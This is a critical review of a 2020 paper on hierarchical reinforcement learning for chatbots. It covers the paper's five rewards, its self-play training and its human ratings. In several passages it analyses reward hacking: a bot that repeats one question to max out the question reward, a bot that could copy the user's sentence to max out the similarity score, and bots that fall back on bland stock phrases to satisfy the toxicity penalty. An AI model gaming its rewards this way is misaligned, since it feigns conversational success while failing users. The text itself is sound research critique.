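# Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog (Saleh, Jaques and colleagues, AAAI 2020)

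## The problem and the method: rewarding whole replies as well as words

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* is a machine learning paper by Abdelrhman Saleh, Natasha Jaques, Asma Ghandeharioun, Judy Hanwen Shen and Rosalind Picard. Saleh was at Harvard University and the others were at the MIT Media Lab; Saleh and Jaques contributed equally. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published it in April 2020, in the proceedings of its annual conference. The paper introduces variational hierarchical reinforcement learning (VHRL), a training method for open-domain dialog, which is conversation on any subject with no fixed task to complete.

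Saleh and colleagues claim that a chatbot learns better when training rewards its choices at the level of whole replies as well as single words. The benefit should be largest for qualities that only show over several turns, such as not repeating oneself. They also claim that people who chatted with the resulting bot rated it above the alternatives, which included a Transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. To their knowledge, they were the first to apply hierarchical reinforcement learning to open-domain dialog and the first to use reinforcement learning to make such a chatbot less toxic. Their own models were small recurrent networks from 2019, so the results are about chatbots of that period.

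### Why imitation was not enough

Chatbots of this kind learned by maximum likelihood, which means training adjusted the model to make each word that came next in recorded conversations more probable. But a phrase like "i don't know" is a fairly probable reply to almost anything. In one sample from the paper, the Transformer gave that reply to a greeting. In another, it asked a user the same question about music twice in a row.

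Part of the problem was how the models produced variety. Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues* that an ordinary recurrent model introduces randomness only when it samples a word. Each sampled word has to fit the words just before it but is only weakly connected to anything further off, so the model learns local patterns and neglects the conversation as a whole. The models also produced offensive output because they were trained to imitate text from online forums and film scripts, including the insults in it.

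Reinforcement learning changes the target. The chatbot writes its own text, a program scores the result, and training shifts the chatbot towards whatever scored well. In the standard vocabulary the chatbot is an agent. It faces a state s, here the conversation so far, and takes an action a. Its policy π(a | s) is the probability it gives to each action in each state. A reward r is the score that follows an action, and the return adds up all the rewards from that point on:

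Rₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. To learn from returns, Saleh and colleagues used REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The agent samples an action, collects the return, and then takes a small step that reduces the loss

L = −Rₜ ln π(aₜ | sₜ).

The step makes the sampled action more likely in that state if the return was positive and less likely if it was negative, and the step grows with the size of the return. Saleh, Jaques and colleagues also standardised each reward by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so a below-average score counts as a punishment even when the raw score is positive.

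REINFORCE works without the derivative of the score with respect to the words, so the designer can reward anything a program can measure. The paper uses five such rewards, which favour positive sentiment, questions and relevance, and penalise repetition and toxicity.

### The credit problem

Most earlier work on open-domain dialog treated every word as an action. In this paper's models, that means choosing among 20,000 words at each step, whereas a typical Atari-playing agent chooses among a few tens of moves. Replies could run to 30 words, so a bot that speaks three times may make up to 90 such choices. Training has to divide a score for the conversation among those choices, a problem called credit assignment.

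In an invented example, a bot says "i play guitar at home", then "that sounds fun", then, when the user asks about the weekend, "i play guitar at home" again. The last reply gets a repetition penalty of −2 and the other two get 0. With γ = 0.9, the return is −2 for the last reply, −1.8 for the middle one and −1.62 for the first. If every word shares the return of its reply, REINFORCE pushes down the probability of all thirteen words. But "that sounds fun" had nothing to do with the repetition, and the guitar was a good topic the first time. The mistake was going back to the guitar in the third reply, which is penalized only slightly more than the others. Over thousands of conversations the undeserved penalties tend to cancel, because "that sounds fun" also turns up in chats that go well, but the noise slows learning.

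If each reply is treated as one action, the same penalty applies to three choices instead of thirteen. Two of those choices still didn't contribute to the penalty, so the hierarchy reduces the problem of assigning blame across turns but doesn't remove it. The bot can now be steered away from a topic with one adjustment instead of separate adjustments for five words. This works only if the reply-level choice determines what the reply is about.

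Treating whole replies as actions is difficult because there are far too many possible replies. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10¹²⁹ different strings of thirty words. The policy needs a compact representation of what sort of reply to give, and Saleh and colleagues found one in an existing model.

### VHRED, the model they started from

That model is VHRED, the variational hierarchical recurrent encoder-decoder of Serban and colleagues. It produces a reply in four steps. (An utterance is one speaker's whole turn.)

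1. The encoder, a recurrent network, reads the latest utterance word by word and compresses it into a vector.
2. The context network takes in that vector and updates its running summary of the conversation. It updates once per utterance rather than once per word, which should help it keep track of what came earlier.
3. Further layers turn the summary into the mean μ and variance Σ of a normal distribution, and the model draws a random vector z from that distribution. In this paper z has 600 numbers.
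4. The decoder, another recurrent network, receives z together with the context summary and writes the reply one word at a time.

The model makes the random draw in step 3 before it generates the first word. Serban and colleagues meant the draw to set broad features of the reply, such as its topic or sentiment, and leave the wording to the decoder.

During pretraining, a separate part of the network computes a better-informed distribution for z from both the context and the real reply. The decoder learns to reconstruct the reply from samples of this distribution. Training also penalizes the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the informed distribution and the one that step 3 computes from context alone, because only the context is available once the chatbot is in use.

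For pretraining, Saleh and colleagues scraped 109,000 conversations from a Reddit forum for casual conversation. Earlier work by several of them had found that this source gave better conversations than the usual collection of film dialogs. Every model they trained by reinforcement learning in this study started from the resulting VHRED weights.

### The VHRL loss

Hierarchical reinforcement learning usually has a manager, which makes slow, broad decisions, and a worker, which carries them out in small steps. Saleh and colleagues read VHRED in those terms. The manager is the part of the model that chooses z for a reply, and the worker is the decoder, which chooses the words. VHRL then applies REINFORCE to both at once by minimising

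L = −( α Rₜᵐ ln p(zₜ | sₜ) + β Rₜʷ ln π(aₜ | zₜ, sₜ) ).

Here sₜ is the conversation up to utterance t, and zₜ is the vector the manager drew. Because z is continuous, p(zₜ | sₜ) is a density, the value of the manager's normal distribution at zₜ. The worker's action aₜ is the whole reply. Its probability π(aₜ | zₜ, sₜ) is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given zₜ, the conversation and the words before it, so its logarithm is a sum over words. Rₜᵐ and Rₜʷ are the manager's and worker's returns, and the constants α and β weight the two terms. The minus sign turns a quantity to maximise into a loss to minimise.

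The manager's term moves the mean μ towards the sampled z after a good return and away from it after a bad one. Moving towards z makes vectors like it more likely in similar conversations. If α is zero, only the word-level term remains, which is plain REINFORCE, the paper's main comparison.

With two separate returns, a designer can give each level different rewards. For example, a reward based on repetition across turns could go only to the manager, and one based on wording only to the worker. For simplicity, though, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues gave both levels the same rewards throughout. Their appendix lists the network sizes and the weights on the five rewards but omits α and β, so readers can't tell how much of the training signal went to each level.

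In earlier hierarchical systems for mazes and Atari games, researchers generally trained the two levels separately. The worker often optimized for sub-goals, which could lead it away from the real reward. VHRL gives both levels the real reward and trains the whole network together. Gradients from the worker's words flow back through the context network, and gradients from both levels flow into the encoder.

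Saleh and colleagues give two reasons for joint training. A continuous vector of 600 numbers is hard to choose well, and they thought the manager would struggle to learn without a signal from the decoder. Joint training also lets the decoder shape the representations that the encoder builds, which makes optimisation easier. They also trained a version with the worker's gradients blocked from the manager, and human raters scored it lower.

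### Self-play

REINFORCE needs conversations to learn from, and collecting them from live users is slow and expensive. Saleh, Jaques and colleagues therefore used self-play, in which the model converses with a copy of itself that stands in for the user and does not learn. Each conversation opens with a random sentence from the training data, and the model and its copy then take three turns each, for seven utterances in all. The researchers kept conversations this short because they found that longer ones were more likely to degenerate and wander off topic.

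The three-reply limit matters because the paper's main argument is about long-term conversational rewards, and three replies is a short horizon. Over that horizon, most of the benefit the hierarchy can bring comes from replacing up to thirty word choices with one choice of z, and little comes from planning across turns. The simulated user is also an imitation-trained VHRED with the usual faults, so a strategy that scores well against it may not suit a person. The authors recognised this second problem and tested their bots on live human users, which most work of the time did not do.

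### Does the decoder use z at all?

The most serious objection to the design, which predates the paper, is that a decoder like VHRED's can learn to ignore z, so that the reply comes out much the same whatever vector the model draws. In *A Hierarchical Latent Structure for Variational Conversation Modeling*, Park, Cho and Kim (2018) trained VHRED on film dialog and found that the KL term fell towards zero, a sign that z had stopped carrying any information about the reply beyond what the context gave. Serban and colleagues had tried to prevent this by hiding a quarter of the words from the decoder during training and phasing in the KL penalty. Park and colleagues did both, but the KL term still collapsed. Hiding half or three quarters of the words only delayed the collapse.

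They attributed the failure to two causes. First, the recurrent networks are strong enough to predict the next utterance on their own. Second, even a large set of conversations contains only one or very few replies to any given context, so a network can memorise the pairing without using a random vector. When they gave the decoder only z, without the context summary, the KL term still went to zero, this time with the distributions of z shrunk to near-points, one for each context. When they scored VHRED, with and without the hidden words, its KL values lay between 0.11 and 0.46 per word, and getting a meaningful value depended on stopping training early. An extra training loss that made z predict which words the reply contains raised the KL to 1.17 on film dialog and 2.02 on technical-support chats, but the model then predicted real replies less well. Chow, Tulepbergenov and colleagues (2022),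 in *A Mixture-of-Expert Approach to RL-based Dialogue Management*, later raised the same concern about VHRED's objective and weakened the KL constraint in their own model to avoid the problem.

Either kind of collapse would hurt VHRL. If the decoder ignores z, the return does not depend on which z the model drew, so the manager's updates average to zero and only add noise. If the distribution of z has shrunk to a point, the draws hardly differ, so there are no distinct choices of z for REINFORCE to compare.

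Saleh and colleagues report no KL value for their pretrained model, and no trial in which they kept the conversation fixed, varied z and looked for a change in the reply. Their evidence is indirect. VHRL and word-level REINFORCE start from the same weights and are trained on the same rewards, so where VHRL does better, the manager's term is a natural explanation. But the gain cannot be credited to z alone, because the word-level gradients also flow through the manager, and the context network feeds the decoder directly as well as through z. Training could have improved the replies through the direct route. The version with blocked gradients does not isolate z's contribution either, since it changes how the levels learn but leaves z in place.

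### Other work that treats the reply as the action

A cleaner test would keep the decoder fixed and reward only the choice of z. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019) had already done this for dialogs with a task. In its method, latent action reinforcement learning (LaRL), the decoder also sees nothing except z, so any improvement has to come through z. On a benchmark of tourist enquiries, LaRL and word-level training both completed about 79% of dialogs successfully, but the word-level model's language became much worse in the process. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real human text, rose from 3.98 to 17.11, while LaRL's rose from 4.05 to 5.22. In a negotiation game, LaRL used 202 distinct replies, while the word-level model ended up with five, which it repeated until the simulated opponent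 gave in.

This is better evidence for reply-level actions than anything in the VHRL design itself, although it comes from tasks with a clear goal rather than open conversation. Zhao and colleagues got their good results with a z made of discrete categories. With a normally distributed z, the kind VHRL uses, they found REINFORCE unstable and prone to diverge, and they suspected that exploration was reaching vectors the decoder hadn't been trained on. VHRL's joint training may help here, because the decoder can adapt as z moves, but a fixed decoder would better protect the language from degrading. In *Taming Continuous Posteriors for Latent Variational Dialogue Policies*, Vlastelica, Ernst and Szarvas (2022) later got a normally distributed z to beat the discrete kind on the tourist benchmark, using a penalty for moving away from the original distribution, among other changes. But some of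 the replies counted as successful were incoherent strings of hotel names and phone numbers.

Work on large language models has kept the two levels and mostly dropped the latent vector. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) uses the text of the reply as the high-level action, so there is no latent vector z for a decoder to ignore. One network learns to estimate the future reward of a whole utterance, and that estimate serves as the reward for training the word-by-word policy within the turn. With models of up to 7 billion parameters, Zhou and colleagues reported learning from about a hundredth of the data that standard methods needed.

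Cao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *ATPO*, use the same two-level description for medical dialogs in which a model must question a patient before answering. They test reply-level credit fairly directly by comparing two forms of PPO, a widely used successor to REINFORCE that limits the size of each update. One form estimated a value for every token (a word or piece of a word), while the other estimated one value per reply and gave all the reply's tokens equal credit. Across three model sizes and three sets of questions, the reply-level form did better in five comparisons, tied in one and did worse in three, and most of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. They got larger gains from trying several alternative replies at uncertain points in a dialog.

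The case for assigning credit to whole turns looks stronger for agents that search and use tools over many turns. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 2,048 runs of a search agent, with a second network estimating future reward at each token. In the median run, 89.5% of the variation in those estimates was between turns rather than within them. Their method therefore sets the average credit for each turn first, then adjusts the credit for individual tokens around that average.

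## Automatic measurements: what the five rewards changed

Saleh and colleagues trained some bots on a single reward and others on all five together. A program computed the rewards from the bots' replies in self-play, so what the bots learned depended on exactly what each formula counted.

### How the rewards are computed

For sentiment they used DeepMoji, a network trained on Twitter posts that takes in a piece of text and gives a probability to each of 64 common emojis. Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, had given every emoji a weight, higher for cheerful ones than for unhappy ones. The reward is the weighted sum

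sentiment = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₆₄p₆₄,

where pᵢ is the probability of emoji i and wᵢ is its weight. Saleh, Jaques and colleagues chose it because emotion helps create a sense of understanding between people who are talking.

A reply gets the question reward when it contains both a question word and a question mark. The reward is there because asking questions is part of active listening, but the rule is a crude test of that. If the question words are the usual ones ("what", "how", "why" and so on), "do you like music?" gets no reward, while "what???" gets the full reward.

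The repetition penalty counts the words in a reply that the bot has already used in its earlier turns, excluding question words and stop words (very common words such as "the" and "you"). The measure comes from *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), in which See, Roller and colleagues found that repetition was by far their chatbots' biggest problem. When they suppressed it, crowdworkers gave the bots scores close to those of human partners on everything except how human the bots seemed. See and colleagues adjusted word probabilities while the bot was writing, whereas Saleh and colleagues used the measure as a reward in training.

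For similarity, a network called the Universal Sentence Encoder turns the user's utterance and the bot's reply into vectors u and v. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|),

which reaches 1 when the vectors point the same way. The authors wanted to encourage paraphrasing and matching of style, and to correct the tendency of dialog models to ignore what the user had said. The evidence for this reward was weaker. See and colleagues tried four strengths of a similar control and none beat leaving it off. At a high setting, their bot answered a question about coffee with a list of drinks. There is also an obvious shortcut, since a reply that copies the user's sentence scores a perfect 1, and the repetition penalty covers only the bot's own earlier words.

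The toxicity penalty is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is toxic. The classifier combines two simple statistical methods, naive Bayes and logistic regression. It was trained on 160,000 online comments labelled for toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity hate. In the slides for their conference talk, Saleh and colleagues said they penalized toxicity because a model that reproduces the statistics of human language will not necessarily treat people better.

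### The learning curves

Reinforcement learning moved all five measures in the intended direction from the VHRED baseline. The trained bots also beat the Transformer on every measure except similarity, where the Transformer scored well but was much more repetitive than VHRED. These curves show that training improved the rewards it targeted, but they can't show that the conversations got better, because they plot the same scores the bots were trained to raise.

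VHRL and word-level REINFORCE did equally well on sentiment and toxicity. VHRL did better on repetition and similarity, and REINFORCE did better on questions.

Saleh and colleagues explain the first four results by whether a quality depends on single words or on the whole reply. Word-level training can learn to make replies more cheerful or less abusive because these qualities depend largely on individual words. Repetition of earlier replies and relevance to what the user just said depend on the whole reply, which VHRL can shift with a single choice of z.

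The pattern fits, and the authors had named repetition and similarity as the qualities they meant to test VHRL on. But I would call the support modest, for several reasons:

- The repetition reward counts repeated words, while the explanation is about repeated sentences.
- Similarity involves only the user's latest utterance and the reply, so an advantage there says nothing about longer-term goals.
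- VHRL adds a second term to the loss, which can change the size of the updates as well as their level. Without the values of α and β, it is hard to rule out that REINFORCE with larger steps would have caught up.
- The shaded bands on the curves are standard deviations, but the caption doesn't say whether they are taken over training runs or over conversations.

A sharper test would have been to give the repetition penalty to the manager alone in one run and to the worker alone in another.

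### The repeated question

REINFORCE scored highest on questions by exploiting the reward. It quickly learned to ask a single question over and over, as Saleh explains in his undergraduate thesis, *Towards Social and Interpretable Neural Dialog Systems* (2020). The reward doesn't fall when a question is repeated, so no policy can score higher than this one. It was still the worse chatbot, and people who chatted with both question-trained bots gave the VHRL one much higher ratings.

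The reward doesn't discourage VHRL from using the same trick. In one published sample, the VHRL bot trained on the question reward asked what the user did for fun, then what they liked to do in their life, and two turns later what music they listened to. The first two are nearly the same question in different words. Saleh and colleagues don't say why VHRL avoided outright repetition. Drawing a fresh random z for each reply may have kept the wording varied, or VHRL may have been slower to find the exploit, and either would lower its curve.

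Earlier work had pointed to problems with rewarding questions. When See and colleagues raised the probability of question words, they got replies such as "What???????", which would earn full marks under the VHRL paper's rule. Ghandeharioun and colleagues, a group that included four of the VHRL paper's five authors, had cautioned that just asking questions in self-play could make replies less diverse. The reward also sets no upper limit on how often the bot asks, although See and colleagues found that their bot was most engaging when only about 66% of its replies contained a question. The rate in their human conversations was 29%.

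### The swearing test

A bot can lower a classifier's score without becoming less abusive, so the authors added a check that didn't use the classifier. They gave each model the 10,000 utterances of the test set and counted the replies with swear words. The VHRED baseline swore in 1.5% of its replies, or about 150. Training against toxicity cut this to less than a third, or fewer than 50 replies. The paper reports this reduction for reinforcement learning in general, not separately for VHRL and REINFORCE.

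A drop from 150 to under 50 is much too large to be chance variation between replies. But the count is only partly independent of the classifier. Obscenity was one of the labels in the classifier's training data, so swear words are probably among its strongest cues, and a bot trained to lower its score would drop them first. The count also misses insults without swearing and replies that politely agree with something hateful.

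The published samples suggest another way to satisfy the toxicity reward. When told it was an idiot, the toxicity-trained VHRL bot answered "i'm in my sunroom a lot and it's a big deal to me." The sentiment-trained bot greeted a user with almost the same sentence, ending in "it's a great time!" Two samples prove little, but the bots seem to be reusing a pleasant stock phrase. Such a phrase satisfies the toxicity reward because it is harmless, even if it is unrelated to what the user said.

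The authors' claim to be the first to use reinforcement learning against toxicity in open-domain dialog is plausible if read narrowly. They cite two 2019 projects, one of them Jaques's, that rewarded positive sentiment in conversation, which would also discourage a good deal of abuse. They added a reward aimed directly at toxicity. This was a small step from existing work, and the swearing test is reasonable evidence that the reward had some effect.

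### Combining the rewards

For the bots trained on all the rewards at once, the reward r was a weighted sum of the five standardised scores, with repetition and toxicity entering as penalties. Repetition had a weight of 0.5, questions 0.25, sentiment 0.15, and similarity and toxicity 0.05 each. Saleh and colleagues list these weights in their appendix without giving a reason for them. Because the scores are standardised, a change of one standard deviation in repetition moves the reward ten times as much as the same change in toxicity. If the scores varied independently, each would contribute to the variance of r in proportion to the square of its weight, so repetition would account for about 74% of the variance, questions for 18%, sentiment for 7%, and similarity and toxicity for under 1% each.

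This understates the effect of toxicity in one respect, because toxic replies are rare. Suppose the classifier gave 1.5% of replies a score of 1 and the rest 0. The standard deviation would be about 0.12, so a toxic reply would score about 8.2 standard deviations above a clean one. The difference in reward would be about 0.05 × 8.2 = 0.41, nearly as much as one standard deviation of repetition. The combined reward can therefore still penalize a clearly toxic reply, but small differences in toxicity between ordinary replies barely affect it.

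Saleh, Jaques and colleagues argue for combining rewards because the objectives sometimes conflict, which makes the total hard to exploit with a trivial strategy. A bot that repeats one question gets the question reward but is penalised for repeating words. See and colleagues had found a similar conflict. Their bot, set to ask a question in every reply, did so 98% of the time. When they also penalised repeated word pairs, the rate fell to 80%, because pairs like "do you" appear in so many questions.

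But the VHRL paper's penalty exempts stop words and question words, which removes much of that conflict. The exemption is sensible, since a bot needs those words to ask anything. However, on most stop-word lists, "how are you?" consists entirely of exempt words, so a bot could ask it every turn without penalty. A bot could also avoid the penalty by rotating stock questions, because training conversations gave it only three turns. Three questions with no content words in common would earn the full question reward with no repetition penalty, and those two terms make up three quarters of the total reward weight.

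Combining rewards therefore prevents some exploits but not others. Saleh and colleagues also describe toxicity as one of the rewards that are harder to exploit. That seems wrong when it is the only reward, since any bland sentence would satisfy it. They don't report how many distinct replies the bots trained on combined rewards gave, or any search for new exploits. Their argument for combining rewards is reasonable as a design principle, but their automatic measurements don't test it.

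### What a toxicity score leaves out

The classifier outputs the probability that an utterance is toxic, but the reward treats this as an amount of harm. The bot is therefore penalised more for a mild insult that scores near 1 than for a veiled threat that gets a middling score. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) make the same point about Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*: text scored at 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than text scored at 0.5, but not more severely toxic. They also warn that such classifiers were trained on people's comments in online discussions and weren't built for text written by a model. The VHRL classifier was also trained on comments, so it has the same weakness.

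Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, tested how far automatic toxicity scores can be trusted as a target. They reduced the toxicity of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model by filtering its training data, filtering its output and using a classifier to steer generation. For harmless prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations would be scored as toxic fell from 44% to 1% with the strongest filtering. Human raters also found the treated models less toxic, so on average the scores reflected human judgments.

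After strong detoxification, raters judged most of the texts that still scored as highly toxic to be false alarms, often caused by the mention of an identity group. Classifiers learn this error when words such as "gay" are unusually common in the toxic part of their training data. They also tend to give higher toxicity scores to African-American English. Models detoxified using these scores became worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. Welbl and colleagues concluded that high automatic scores are of limited use for reducing toxicity further once the obvious cases are gone.

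They did not use reinforcement learning, but the same risk applies to it and may be greater, because a bot trained on a score gets the same penalty for a false alarm as for real abuse. It could learn to stop mentioning certain groups altogether. Saleh and colleagues didn't check for this, and counting swear words would not detect it. A better check could use the roughly 2 million comments that Jigsaw, the Google unit that helped develop Perspective, released to help researchers measure this bias. The comments are labelled for both toxicity and mentions of identities.

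Perspective API will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and users will get no direct help switching to an alternative. Researchers will then be unable to score new models with it, which will make the many published results that rely on it harder to reproduce or compare.

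## Human ratings: what people thought of the chatbots

Saleh and colleagues recruited 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, to test whether higher rewards led to better conversation. The workers chatted with the bots on neural.chat, a website several of the same researchers had built for this purpose.

Workers could type whatever they liked. After at least three turns, they could end the chat and rate it from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity and contingency (how much the bot's replies depended on what the user had said), for a total between 4 and 28. Because workers could chat for as long as they wanted, the researchers also recorded chat length as a sign of engagement. One study compared ten bots, each trained on a single reward with either VHRL or REINFORCE. The other compared six bots, four trained on all five rewards and two with no reinforcement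 learning.

Ferguson, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) published the site's code as *Neural Chat Web*. In Mechanical Turk studies, it directs workers to bots they haven't rated yet, and it can pick the bot at random and hide its name. It measures chat length in exchanges, each consisting of one user message and the bot's reply. It also stores an empathy rating, which the VHRL paper's tables don't include.

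The published averages imply that about 50 people rated each bot. All sixteen average chat lengths are multiples of 0.02, as averages of 50 whole numbers must be. The average ratings are consistent with 45 to 50 raters per bot.

### Why live chat

People raise subjects that a bot's self-play partner never would, and they notice when a bot repeats a stock phrase. The live chats were also longer, averaging 11 to 13 exchanges, compared with three replies per bot in self-play.

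Ghandeharioun and colleagues argued for evaluating chatbots through live chat in the platform's first study. Most researchers at the time used static evaluation, in which a judge reads a few lines of conversation and rates or compares possible replies. In that first study, a bot answered "you're weird" with "i'm sorry", which looks fine on its own, but the bot had already apologised repeatedly in the live chat.

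They also ran a static comparison, in which the judges barely agreed. The median Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.18 for bots trained on film dialog and 0.12 for those trained on Reddit. But in live chat, across 565 ratings of twelve bots, the Reddit-trained bots scored higher than the film-trained ones (p < 0.001), and bots with an extra training signal for emotion and sentence meaning scored higher than those without it (p = 0.003). The study found no significant difference between VHRED and two related designs, although the VHRL paper cites it as showing that VHRED was the most effective.

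The same study gave some support to the rewards. Perplexity and the other usual automatic scores had correlations below 0.5 with the human ratings, while a weighted mix of sentiment, similarity, question-asking and related measures, computed on self-play conversations, had a correlation above 0.7. But none of the twelve bots in that study had been trained to raise this mix, and a measure that predicts quality in such bots can stop predicting it once a bot is trained to raise that measure.

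Reviewers for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, raised this problem with the paper by Ghandeharioun and colleagues. One said the self-play score was easy to game, and another asked how self-play differs from talking to real users with very different personalities. A reviewer also objected that the paper made the older method, static evaluation, look worse than it was, because its judges often see several earlier turns. Ghandeharioun and colleagues advised anyone optimising the score to have the bot talk to a separate model or a fixed copy of itself. VHRL's training fits this advice, but its reward curves still come from self-play, so the live ratings matter more than the curves.

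### Six bots compared

These are the average ratings from the study of the combined reward.

| Bot | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Contingency | Total | Chat length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VHRL | 2.91 | 4.65 | 4.26 | 2.67 | 14.49 | 12.84 |
| VHRED (no reinforcement learning) | 2.84 | 4.53 | 4.43 | 2.47 | 14.27 | 10.94 |
| REINFORCE | 2.89 | 4.47 | 3.67 | 2.80 | 13.84 | 11.60 |
| Transformer (no reinforcement learning) | 2.62 | 4.17 | 3.23 | 2.34 | 12.36 | 11.28 |
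| VHRL, levels trained separately | 2.46 | 4.15 | 3.61 | 2.02 | 12.24 | 12.14 |
| Batch Ψ-learning | 2.17 | 3.89 | 3.13 | 1.98 | 11.17 | 11.44 |

Workers rated all six bots poorly, and none averaged as high as 3 out of 7 for quality. VHRL had the highest total score, but it beat VHRED, the model it started from, by only 0.22 points on a scale from 4 to 28. It scored 0.07 higher on quality, 0.12 higher on fluency and 0.20 higher on contingency, but 0.17 lower on diversity. In the slides for their conference talk, Saleh and colleagues listed quality, fluency, total score and chat length as VHRL's gains and didn't mention diversity.

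The paper's rating tables have no error bars, but the platform's first study allows a rough estimate. In that study, 36 people rated a VHRED trained on the same Reddit data, and the 90% intervals were about ±0.4 for quality and contingency and ±0.5 for fluency and diversity. Those intervals imply a standard deviation s for one person's total of about 3.1 if the four ratings vary independently, or 6.1 if they rise and fall together. With 46 raters for VHRL and 49 for VHRED, numbers that fit the published averages, the 90% margin on the difference between their totals is

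1.645 × s × √(1/46 + 1/49),

which comes to between 1.0 and 2.1 points. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found the ratings strongly correlated, so the lower figure is optimistic. VHRL's lead of 0.22 is far inside either margin.

If the same workers rated both bots, comparing each worker's two scores would reduce the margin of error by accounting for how harshly or generously each person rates. But a lead of 0.22 would exceed that smaller margin only if workers' total scores for the two bots had a correlation of about 0.95, which is implausible for single chats with bots this erratic.

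In their abstract, Saleh and colleagues claim "significant improvements" in human evaluation over state-of-the-art dialog models. The claim is reasonable for the Transformer, which VHRL beat by 2.13 points, but it isn't supported for VHRED, the comparison that shows what the new training added. They also say that word-level REINFORCE slightly reduced conversation quality while VHRL increased it. The drop was 0.43 and the rise was 0.22, and both could easily be noise. The ratings do support the weaker claim that training on the five rewards didn't clearly lower people's ratings of the bot, though this holds about as well for REINFORCE as for VHRL.

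A method without reinforcement learning had done at least as well. In the platform's first study, the extra signal for emotion and meaning raised the sum of the same four ratings for the Reddit-trained VHRED from 14.42 to 14.82. That gain of 0.40 is also too small to trust for a single pair of bots. Ghandeharioun and colleagues could detect an overall effect only when they pooled six such pairs. The VHRL study did not include this version of VHRED, so nobody knows which of the two would have scored higher.

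### Training the two levels separately

In one version of VHRL, the researchers trained the manager and worker separately, alternating between them and blocking the worker's gradients from reaching the manager. This version scored 2.25 points below the jointly trained one, and Saleh and colleagues concluded that joint training is an important part of the method.

The gap is large enough to take seriously. The separately trained bot also finished 2.03 points below the untuned VHRED, so this kind of training probably made the bot worse. The manager may have moved z into regions where the decoder wrote poor replies, similar to what Zhao and colleagues suspected of normally distributed vectors in their own experiments. But this version changed both the training schedule and the gradient path, so the result doesn't show which change was responsible.

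### One reward at a time

In the table for the single-reward study, all ten printed totals are between 1.2 and 1.6 points lower than the sum of the four ratings beside them. The preprint and the published version both contain this mismatch and don't explain it, so this report gives the printed totals and the sums.

| Reward | Method | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Contingency | Printed total | Sum of ratings | Chat length |
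|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | VHRL | 3.27 | 4.86 | 4.47 | 2.88 | 14.14 | 15.48 | 11.68 |
| Questions | REINFORCE | 2.39 | 4.08 | 2.45 | 2.31 | 9.80 | 11.23 | 12.98 |
| Repetition | VHRL | 3.00 | 4.39 | 4.41 | 2.84 | 13.12 | 14.64 | 10.66 |
| Repetition | REINFORCE | 2.74 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 2.30 | 11.92 | 13.34 | 11.52 |
| Toxicity | VHRL | 2.76 | 4.58 | 4.34 | 2.64 | 12.82 | 14.32 | 11.32 |
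| Toxicity | REINFORCE | 2.71 | 4.12 | 4.06 | 2.55 | 11.98 | 13.44 | 10.74 |
| Sentiment | VHRL | 2.72 | 4.30 | 4.32 | 2.50 | 12.28 | 13.84 | 11.12 |
| Sentiment | REINFORCE | 2.80 | 4.55 | 3.90 | 2.43 | 12.43 | 13.68 | 11.02 |
| Similarity | VHRL | 2.51 | 3.92 | 3.67 | 2.22 | 11.14 | 12.32 | 11.56 |
| Similarity | REINFORCE | 2.71 | 4.20 | 3.86 | 2.73 | 12.10 | 13.50 | 12.36 |

In the printed totals, VHRL beat REINFORCE on questions, repetition and toxicity but lost on similarity and sentiment. Using the sums instead gives VHRL a narrow win on sentiment and the same winner in the other four comparisons.

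Among bots trained to ask questions, VHRL's total rating was 14.14 and REINFORCE's was 9.80, the only gap between the two methods that is clearly too large to be noise. Nearly half of it comes from the diversity ratings, where people marked down the REINFORCE bot for asking the same question repeatedly. Across all five rewards, VHRL's printed totals averaged 1.05 points higher than REINFORCE's, but without the question bots the average lead falls to 0.23. The study is good evidence that VHRL avoided this bad exploit of the question reward, but weak evidence that it is generally the better way to train on these rewards.

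The ratings also disagree with the learning curves on similarity and questions, where the bot with the better reward score got the worse ratings. On repetition, the two agree. The VHRL similarity bot got the lowest contingency rating of the ten bots. Saleh and colleagues pointed out that the Transformer also had high similarity scores and low contingency ratings. The similarity reward doesn't seem to capture what people mean by a relevant reply.

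The study didn't include an untuned VHRED, so it can rank the rewards against each other but can't show that any of them is better than using no reward. "Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog" nevertheless presents this table as evidence that its rewards improve conversation.

The VHRED total from the six-bot study can't reliably fill that gap. The two studies were separate and had no bot in common, so there is no way to adjust for one group of workers rating more generously than the other. The error in the printed totals makes comparisons across the studies even less reliable. By printed total, the question-trained VHRL bot falls just below the VHRL bot trained on all five rewards (14.14 against 14.49), but by the sum of ratings it is a full point above. A direct comparison of those two bots would have been useful, because the paper argues for combining the rewards.

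### Does a longer chat mean a better one?

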